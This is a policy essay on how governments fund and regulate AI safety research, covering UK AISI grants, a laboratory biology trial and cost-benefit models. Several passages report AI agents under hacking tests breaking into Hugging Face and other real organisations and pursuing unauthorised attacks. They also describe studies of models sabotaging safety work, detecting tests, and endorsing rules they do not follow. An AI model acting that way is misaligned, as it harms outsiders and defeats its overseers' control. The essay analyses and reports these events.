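O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety research that they knew well from a list of 105, and 53 did so. Respondents scored their agreement with two statements about each area. The first, scored from 1 to 5, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores.

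Predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with 21.25 out of 25. Testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, with 20.22. These rankings are shaky because each expert rated only a few areas, and only three scored the importance of the top one.

A high score also does not show that an area needs public money, because the experts did not judge whether companies would do the research anyway. Developers already test whether their models can help with weapons, for example. Better candidates are subjects that experts rate highly and companies neglect, such as interactions between AI systems. Every area in that category ranked in the top 30, and Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers mainly about such interactions.

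Experts considered some security work important but too big for a $10 million grant. They rated controlling access to models 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for likely progress. Developers have their own reasons to pay for this work, since a thief could copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The case for public funding is stronger where theft would endanger people outside the company.

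The survey left out social effects by design, so it cannot show how addiction or the loss of skills compares with these areas.

### A laboratory trial that dated quickly

Some questions are expensive to answer even when developers want to know. AI models do well in written biology tests, but those tests do not show whether the models can help a beginner with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, the participants had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

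The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models that lacked the usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial found no clear benefit from AI, but there were signs of a small one. People with AI generally got further through the tasks, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

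That range is wide partly because the researchers had expected about 19% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks, and only 6.6% did. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up to work together on safety, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that supports work on biological risks. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Developers can share the cost of a trial through the Forum, much as chemical manufacturers do through consortia. If a few companies want the answer, even an expensive study of harm to outsiders may therefore not need taxpayers' money.

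New models came out during the trial, and participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, developers had released newer models than any in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

The internet-only group's results should stay useful for longer, because they do not depend on a particular AI model. Researchers could test new models on later groups and compare those groups with this one, although such a comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. This would still be a lot of work, since the original participants spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory.

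### The case for relying on developers

Counting published papers probably underestimates developers' research on resistance to misuse. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may keep safety research private for good reasons, because a paper on how to stop an attack can also help attackers get around the defence.

In the study by Strauss and colleagues, safety and reliability research made up 16% of AI developers' papers and 12% of universities' papers. The developers' AI research overall was also cited more. Their 1,527 papers had 119,845 citations, while the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858.

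Nobody else has the same access to AI models as the leading developers. They have internal models that are more capable than the ones they release, and few outsiders can afford to build a comparable model. A university researcher may spend a year studying a model that its developer is about to replace.

Accidents hurt a developer's business. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when an early version of its Bing chatbot threatened users. Developers can sell a more reliable model to hospitals and banks, where mistakes have serious consequences. Safety research sometimes improves the product as well. Researchers first developed training with human feedback as a safety technique, and it made chatbots much more helpful.

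Some people at these companies also care about safety for its own sake. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers Delaney and colleagues found, even though the commercial benefit was uncertain. They suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than its incentives.

These are good reasons to expect developers to study failures their customers notice, and to involve developers in most other safety research. But access to the best data does not give a company a reason to publish a bad result. Unpublished research also does little to help regulators or rivals facing the same problem. A government could have independent researchers do the work and require developers to give them access.

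### When models under test reached outside systems

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

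Both sides of the argument can cite these events. The developers were testing for dangerous abilities, as a regulator would want. OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published their own. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. Those delays were probably expensive, so the companies had a strong reason to prevent another incident.

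The victims were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest one. Developers had not put enough effort into containing their tests, even though they knew the models might be able to hack.

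More research may not have helped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. It does not name the incidents, but a badly configured test sounds like one that they could have prevented. Funding new safety methods does little good if companies don't use existing ones.

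The break-ins also reveal little about slower harms. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI could trace the attack to its own agents within days. If a chatbot gradually made millions of people worse at their jobs, there might be no single event to investigate.

### What the law makes developers test

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that do must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

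California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and must report serious incidents to the state, but they can choose their own tests and do not need an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to judge in detail how such laws will affect the risks.

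California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a chatbot gradually made a million people less skilled, at a cost of $2,000 each. The law would not count the $2 billion total because no single incident caused it. The EU code comes closer to covering effects on users, since manipulation is one of its four risks.

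The AI Act also has rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, where mistakes can harm people who never chose to use the system. The EU postponed these rules in July 2026, and the first will apply from December 2027, according to The National Law Review.

A regulator could require much more research on long-term effects, because it can tie those effects to a particular company's product. The main obstacle is lack of access to usage records. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples, giving accredited auditors more and letting regulators demand the rest. They would also protect companies from some lawsuits if they share data, so that developers have less to fear from what researchers find.

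Research on how different companies' AI systems interact and compare is harder to assign to a developer, because no company controls all the systems involved. The laws mostly apply to each developer's own models, and companies' frameworks define dangerous abilities differently, so even complete test results from every developer might not show whose model is safest. A public laboratory or jointly funded institute could run the same tests on every company's models.

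## What governments fund in AI safety research

Governments support AI safety research mainly by testing AI models themselves, giving grants to outside researchers, providing computing time, and negotiating access to models that the public cannot yet use. The UK does all four.

### Testing models in a public laboratory

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before their developers release them. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 its job adverts put its funding at £66 million a year.

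In a typical test, a developer gives AISI a model and government scientists set it tasks that could reveal dangerous behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the models, which included an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Testing a model before release is more useful than testing it afterwards because the developer can still change or delay it.

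A public laboratory can also make comparisons that companies have little reason to publish. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* reports that two open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute has studied how chatbots persuade people, flatter them and inform voters, topics that most developers' safety frameworks leave out.

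Tests of AI models can be unsafe even when a government runs them. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine test of hacking abilities. It later examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says there is more to do.

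The government plans to expand this work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards. That is nearly two years of funding at the 2025 rate, but the Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. The announcement followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

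### A grant from call to result

AISI's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 new backers had raised the total to over £27 million.

According to the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How to apply*, universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could send a short proposal by 10 September. AISI scheduled a week to choose a shortlist. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor, an expert assigned to the proposal. A separate panel assessed the applications, so the sponsors did not judge proposals they had helped to write.

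The AI Security Institute (AISI) received far more applications for alignment research funding than its budget could cover. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. It had planned to decide in November, and announced the awards in February. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

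Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects. One grant went to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. This matters because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all and still be dangerous. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). With grants capped at £1 million, that is at most £100,000 per researcher per year.

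AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its agreed milestones. This protects public money, but the team has to cover the first month's salaries itself, which a new nonprofit may find much harder than a university would. AISI will consider one payment in advance in exceptional cases. When the project ends, the researchers submit a final report, which AISI checks against what they agreed to do.

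Applicants had to show that their research was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and that their team could deliver it. The criteria did not include whether somebody else would pay for the work. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* says that proposals to its smaller Challenge Fund should offer "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants will claim that nobody else would fund them, but assessors can at least check whether developers already publish similar work.

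### What one study found

By September 2026 the Alignment Project had helped fund *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a study of a prominent method for teaching a model how to behave in situations its developer cannot demonstrate. Before the model learns to act as an assistant, the developer trains it on many documents that describe the behaviour it should have. The developer hopes the model will absorb the principles and apply them to new cases.

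Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run. They trained one model on 190 million tokens, or fragments of text, about a charter with rules for that decision. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the ship the charter required was also the most profitable. When they tested it on cases where the required ship was not the most profitable, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

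The researchers repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the right answer was the profitable ship rather than the one the charter required. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. But when asked about the charter in conversation, it endorsed the rules about as often as before. A developer who only talked to the model would not have noticed the difference.

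Another experiment tested the only two of the charter's seven rules that the worked examples did not cover. With the documents, the largest model followed these rules 53% of the time, up from 19%.

Baines and colleagues found too little public evidence to conclude that the method could solve the main difficulties of making powerful AI systems behave as intended. Their results come from an artificial task, and they gave their models much less further training than a commercial developer would. Even so, a public funder can usefully pay for this kind of finding, because it could stop people relying too heavily on a popular method and gives companies nothing to sell. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving also contributed funding.

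Plans after the first round are less clear. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. By August, according to the Alignment Project's website, AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Gaps between rounds can harm research, because researchers leave when they do not know whether their funding will continue. The US programme for testing old drugs in children led to few changes in drug labels until it had a permanent network of research sites.

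### Separating safety from general AI research

Governments often announce safety research alongside much larger sums for AI in general. The trade body techUK described the October 2026 package as worth more than £600 million, so AISI's £120 million was at most a fifth of it. Most of the rest was for supporting British companies and for using AI, for example to detect disease outbreaks or defend computer networks.

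Two smaller AISI programmes also fund safety research. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the Challenge Fund gives up to £200,000 per project. The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on how AI affects whole systems, such as hospitals or financial markets. AISI reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and 20 won funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public agency, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets a specification.

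UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has a far larger AI budget of £1.6 billion over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, also from the UK government, adds £750 million for a national supercomputer.

| UK programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Extra funding for AISI | £120 million | Safety testing and research |
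| Safeguarded AI | £59 million when it began | Safety research |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, including money from companies and charities | Safety research |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Safety and security research |
| Systemic Safety Grants | At most £4 million for 20 projects | Research on wider effects of AI |
| UKRI's AI budget, 2026–2030 | £1.6 billion | General AI research |
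| National supercomputer | £750 million | General computing |

Adding up the funding for the safety programmes would give a misleading total because the programmes cover different periods, some of the money is private, and AISI's budget may already include its contribution to the grants. The total might also leave out safety research that the general programmes fund without labelling it as such.

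### Other countries

The US counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, far less than AISI receives. The two bodies jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it performed worse than the leading closed American models on hacking tasks.

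The National Science Foundation (NSF) awards most American grants for university computer science. In 2023, the NSF and the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures together awarded $10.9 million for research on safe machine learning. The NSF does not publish a total for AI safety. In *Trust Issues* (2023), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, estimated from a sample of the NSF's AI grants from 2018 to 2022 that about 10–15% of the money went to "trustworthy AI". That category includes privacy and fairness as well as reliability, so the share for preventing severe harm would be smaller. The estimate is also too old to show what the NSF funds now.

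Since 2024, the NSF has run a pilot of a shared computing service called the National AI Research Resource. Researchers apply for time on government machines or for credits donated by companies. The pilot began with an emphasis on safe and trustworthy AI, but it supports all kinds of AI research, so its budget should not be counted as safety funding. All of this depends on the NSF's overall budget, which the administration asked Congress to cut by 57%, to $3.9 billion, for 2026. Congress approved about $8.75 billion.

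Canada set up an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, part of a C$2.4 billion package that was mostly for computing power. The institute funds outside research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and has joined the UK's Alignment Project. CIFAR (2025) puts the contribution at up to $1 million, reserved for Canadian research.

The European Commission's AI Office needs tests mainly to enforce the AI Act. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to develop ways to assess general-purpose models, including for weapons risks and loss of control. Singapore chose an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million, but that money also covered privacy and other "digital trust" technology.

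Charitable funding for AI safety research is small enough that even a modest public programme matters. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, gave about $12 million to technical research on alignment and oversight in 2024. The UK's Alignment Project began with £15 million (about $20 million).

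### Models and computing power that only developers have

Outside AI researchers usually can't get a full copy of a leading model. They can send it questions and read its answers, but they can't see how the developer trained it and may not be able to train it further themselves.

Baines and colleagues ran into this problem. They used models they could download and retrain, with up to 110 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They say their methods probably differ from current practice at the leading companies, and that more openness would help settle whether their results apply there. A developer could therefore dismiss their findings without showing how its own method differs.

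Some research doesn't need a leading model. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another Alignment Project grant, to Stanford professor Ben Van Roy for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Economists at Yale and MIT have a grant to study rules and incentives for AI systems. Researchers can also use open models in place of closed ones. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap between them suggests that open models are often good substitutes, but the estimate is for hacking ability, and an equally capable open model may have had quite different safety training.

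Governments can supply computing power too. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits to the Alignment Project's researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new UK laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The model credits may cost the companies much less than their face value. If it costs a developer 40p to provide what it normally sells for £1, the full £200 million of credits would cost £80 million. These credits are also useful only for research on or with the donors' models.

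Credits for an ordinary commercial service do not let researchers look inside a model or see it before release. AISI has obtained deeper access through agreements with developers and describes its work on model security with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A developer that dislikes a result can offer less access next time. That possibility might make AISI hesitate to publish embarrassing findings, even if no developer threatens it.

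Governments can instead make access compulsory, as the EU's AI Act does by letting the Commission require developers to give it access to general-purpose models for evaluation. But a company acting under orders can do the minimum, whereas one that volunteers may also lend engineers and explain unexpected behaviour. A legal right to access is probably most useful for making voluntary agreements harder to abandon.

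Grant holders still need their own arrangement. AISI could let them work on models inside its laboratory, under the same security rules as its staff. That would cost more than giving them credits, and some research would have to wait for a place. It would also let AISI check results that developers dispute.

### Developers as co-funders

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also back it. These companies are helping to fund research that could show their products are unsafe or that their safety methods don't work.

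OpenAI says its money does not affect which projects are chosen, only how many approved projects can receive funding, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. At an average of £450,000 per project, its contribution would pay for about 12. OpenAI announced the contribution in February 2026, five months after applications closed, so it is unlikely to have influenced who applied in the first round.

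The Alignment Project's rules leave room for companies to influence which projects are funded, because each funder may score applications by its own criteria. Without blocking any proposal outright, a company could give slightly higher marks to projects that might improve its products and slightly lower marks to those that might embarrass it. A later round would also depend partly on whether the companies chose to contribute again.

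Most Alignment Project grants are for developing or understanding methods, and a company that sponsors this work has reason to want accurate results because it might use them. A company that sponsors a test of its own new model has much more to lose, because the test could show that the model is dangerous. It therefore makes sense for taxpayers to pay for tests of particular products and for developers to share the cost of more general research.

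The study by Baines and colleagues is some evidence that the fund will support unwelcome work. It found weaknesses in a method that developers take seriously, and it came out while several of them were backing the fund. But one critical paper about an invented trading company is a mild test. The Health Effects Institute faced a harder test when it reanalysed the research behind limits that its sponsors' industry would have to meet.

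If the fund had refused OpenAI's contribution, it would have lost a fifth of its budget, and the companies would have kept the money while still benefiting from whatever the remaining projects found. A government could accept company money and remove most of the influence that comes with it by asking for several years of funding in advance and giving the companies no vote on individual grants. A compulsory levy would reduce that influence further, because a company could not threaten to leave. Either way, AISI could publish how each funder scored the applications, with the applicants' names removed.

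### Safety findings that speed up AI

Research on making AI systems safer can also make them more capable, as training with human feedback did. A safety grant could in principle do more harm than good if it led to more capable models before anyone knew how to manage their risks.

One Alignment Project grant funds research that could improve both the safety and the performance of AI models. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Their method is meant to make the outcome of training easier to predict, which could help developers steer a model towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance, and a developer could adopt that change without using the research to make models safer.

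AISI found that AI agents solve harder problems when testers allow them more computing power, so tests with a low computing limit can make a model look less capable than it is. Regulators need to know this, but the finding is also useful to people who want to get more out of a model, including criminals.

Developers already pay many researchers to make training faster, so a grant speeds them up only if it finds an improvement before they do. If they would have found the same improvement a few days later, they gain only those few days. Suppose a new method would prevent £50 million of harm but also bring more powerful models forward. If each week of lost preparation costs society £20 million, the grant is worthwhile unless it brings those models forward by more than two and a half weeks.

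Safety methods can also spread more easily when they improve performance. Companies quickly adopted training on human feedback because customers liked the result, but they may never use a method that makes their models slower or less helpful. A rule against funding anything with commercial value would therefore exclude some of the research most likely to change what developers do.

Developers have the most reason to fund research with high commercial value themselves, so a public funder can avoid much of the risk of speeding up AI by giving priority to questions they neglect. It could ask applicants to describe how their findings might speed up AI, and require a larger safety benefit from projects that probably would. It could also restrict publication of a particularly risky result, but this should be rare because other researchers and companies cannot use a secret finding.

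### Why states may leave the cost to one another

As with climate research, a country that pays for a safety study receives only part of the benefit. The UK produces about 3% of the world's economic output. If it also receives about 3% of the benefit, it would gain from paying alone only if the study's value to the world were more than 33 times its cost. If others paid half, the study would need to be worth only about 17 times its cost. Each government also has a reason to hope that another will pay first.

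The UK gets other things in return for its spending. AISI's staff can advise ministers, and its reputation may help it obtain models before release. The government also hopes that safety work will attract investment. These benefits help explain why a country with 3% of world output pays for researchers in Germany and the United States. They are much smaller for the fifth or tenth country to fund this research, so the UK's spending may persuade few others to follow. Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research, which is another sign that governments want something in return.

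In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on the best single contribution from those that depend on the weakest. A safety discovery is mostly of the first kind, because one good laboratory can make it. Using the discovery is closer to the second, because if 11 developers adopt a safeguard and the twelfth does not, a criminal can use the twelfth's model. Governments could therefore leave much of the research to a few countries, but they would still need most countries with advanced developers to act on it.

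*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by researchers from Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from a similar premise and calls for more research on how countries could supply AI safety together. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued in 2024 for a joint international research effort on the risks of AI. One possible model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state's contribution depends on its national income. This limits free-riding among members, although non-members can still read the results.

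AI is a harder subject for such a laboratory than particle physics. CERN owns its accelerator, but an AI laboratory would need private companies to agree to share their leading models. Some governments also see those models as militarily important. A laboratory with enough computing power to study the most advanced systems could help its members build them, and a government that feared this might stay out or withhold its best information.

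Sharing test methods is easier because each country pays for its own staff and none has to hand over a model. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members met in Seoul in 2026 to work on common testing practices. Members have also tested AI agents together, for example to see whether the agents leak sensitive information. A common test lets one institute check another's result, which could save each of them from repeating the whole study.

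This kind of cooperation does not pay for expensive research that no member would do alone. Governments could start with a shared fund for research that reveals little about anyone's models, such as studies of how AI agents from different companies interact. The Alignment Project already shows that several countries can put money into one fund. But as long as the UK runs it and members can reserve their money for their own researchers, the other members would struggle to make up for a cut in the British budget.

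## How much public money AI safety research could justify

Proposals for spending on AI safety vary widely in size. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in AI that is reliable enough for safety-critical uses. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates that the United States could reasonably spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or trillions, on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone.

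### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the roughly $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

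His model has five main inputs:

| Input | Main value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone if nobody spends anything to prevent it (*δ*₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove (*φ*) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove (*ξ*) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
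| Years until the risk arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5–20 |

If society spends a share *s* of GDP every year until then, the remaining risk is

*δ*(*s*) = *δ*₀ × [1 − *φ* + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)ˢᵀ]

Spending 10% of GDP for ten years adds up to one year of GDP. With the model's main values, that would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Because this spending leaves people with less to consume, the optimal amount in the model is the point at which another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as a dollar of consumption.

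Using the main parameter values and giving no weight to future generations, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the best amount to 29.5%.

Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to spend to 8.3% of GDP. Halving the value of a life has the same effect, because the model multiplies the two. If spending could remove only 20% of the risk, the best amount would be 5.9%. Economists have studied the value of a life for decades, but there is very little evidence about the size of the risk or how much of it money could remove, so these two inputs account for most of the uncertainty.

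Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

### Why a 1% risk may not be enough

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but at that value of life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000.

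The March 2025 draft appears to compare one year of lost consumption with a benefit that takes ten years of spending to achieve. If so, it understates the cost by a factor of ten. Correcting this has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. Jones notes that a 0.1% risk would justify no spending, so after the correction a 1% risk would justify none either.

The corrected model still supports very large spending if the risk is higher. With the other inputs at their main values, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Someone who accepts those estimates can still reach his conclusion.

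But the correction undermines Jones's claim that the conclusion holds even for a small risk. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him saying that a 1% probability would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful". In the abstract of his later book chapter, he also says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

The model is also a poor guide to smaller budgets. With the main values, the first $10 billion would remove only about 0.02% of the removable risk. A real funder would start with the most promising projects, so its first $10 billion would probably achieve much more than an average $10 billion out of several trillion.

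The model also doesn't determine what the money should buy. It could pay for better security, slower releases or vaccine stockpiles as well as research, and companies could pay for some of it. In the model's main comparison, most of the cost of covid was lost output, not spending on research.

### What a $10 billion programme would have to achieve

Break-even analysis does not require estimating how much a programme would reduce the risk. *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a page on the discussion site Society Speaks, describes a study that uses this method to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. An October 2025 report by RAND, an American research institute, examines what would have to be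 true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from either study. They show what a $10 billion programme would have to prevent to pay for itself if each death is valued at $10 million.

| Harm | Cost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| A software failure as costly as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage | About $5 billion | Prevent two |
| A disaster that costs $1 trillion | $1 trillion | Lower its probability by 1 percentage point |
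| A pandemic that kills as many Americans as covid (1.3 million) | $13 trillion | Lower its probability by 1 in 1,300 |
| The death of everyone in the United States | $3,400 trillion | Lower its probability by 1 in 340,000 |

The programme looks like an easy choice in the last row because the test is so low that almost any programme would pass it. Nobody could measure a reduction of 1 in 340,000, so a government could not tell afterwards whether the money had achieved it. The calculation also does not help a government choose between a good $10 billion programme and a bad one.

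Smaller accidents are a better test because they happen often enough to count. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular feature of the economy. He cites his earlier work with David Frelinger, which describes plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. If AI accidents came to cost the country $50 billion a year, a $10 billion programme that prevented 4% of that damage for five years would break even.

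However, businesses that use AI would bear part of that $50 billion and would have their own reasons to demand safer products. Public money should go to preventing losses that neither they nor developers have enough reason to prevent.

The United States could afford a programme of this size, but it would be a big change for research agencies. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* puts federal funding for all AI research at about $3.3 billion a year. Spending $10 billion over five years, or $2 billion a year, would increase that by about 60%.

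### Trout's fees and matched funding

A government could also charge developers according to the size of the risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government insures developers against disasters too large for any company to pay for. Each developer would pay a fee whenever it trained a model above a certain size. If experts thought that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million, and halving the risk would save the developer $50 million.

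A government agency would estimate the damage from each type of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities. Experts have little reason to think hard about such questions, and a disaster may never occur to show who was right. Trout therefore wants to pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer, predicts how others will answer, and earns a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if experts expect 10% of the group to call a risk high and 20% do, those who called it high earn the bonus.

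In theory, experts earn most by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same. But developers have a reason to understate the risk, since that could lower their fees. Trout suggests leaving a developer's own answer out when calculating its fee, and making sure most of the experts are independent. Even then, the survey would only collect what experts honestly believe, so the fee will be wrong if they all share the same mistake.

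Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. If developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to a project, its total funding is

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

and the government pays the difference between *F* and what the developers gave. Suppose four developers each give $1 million. The square roots add up to 4, so the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets $4 million and the government adds nothing.

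The formula is meant to stop companies from waiting for each other to pay. When the four developers give equal amounts, an extra dollar from any of them increases the project's funding by about $4. A developer that receives a quarter of the benefit therefore has a reason to keep giving until an extra dollar of research is worth only a dollar to the group.

Developers will consider the public benefit of research only if it affects what they pay, so the matching depends on the fees. Without the fees, developers would mostly fund research that improved their products, and the government would match that spending with public money.

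The matching formula is also easy to cheat. A company that gave $4 million through four seemingly independent subsidiaries would attract $12 million in public money for its favourite project. Trout recommends penalties for fraud and collusion, which would be especially important in an industry with only a few large developers.

Congress may not be willing to create such a scheme. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American experts in early 2025 about 11 types of measure. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. They answered before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some of their minds.

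### Lowering a risk and measuring it

Jones's model and Trout's fees are mainly about lowering a risk. Better safeguards can do this directly, but a study that just measures a risk is useful only if someone makes a better decision because of the result.

Trout's scheme might not do much to encourage that kind of study. Suppose a study is equally likely to raise the experts' estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000 or lower it to 0.5 in 10,000. The developer's fee would rise to $150 million or fall to $50 million, so on average it would stay at $100 million. The developer has no reason to pay for the study unless the result could change what the developer does.

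The following illustration shows what such a study could be worth to a government. The numbers are invented.

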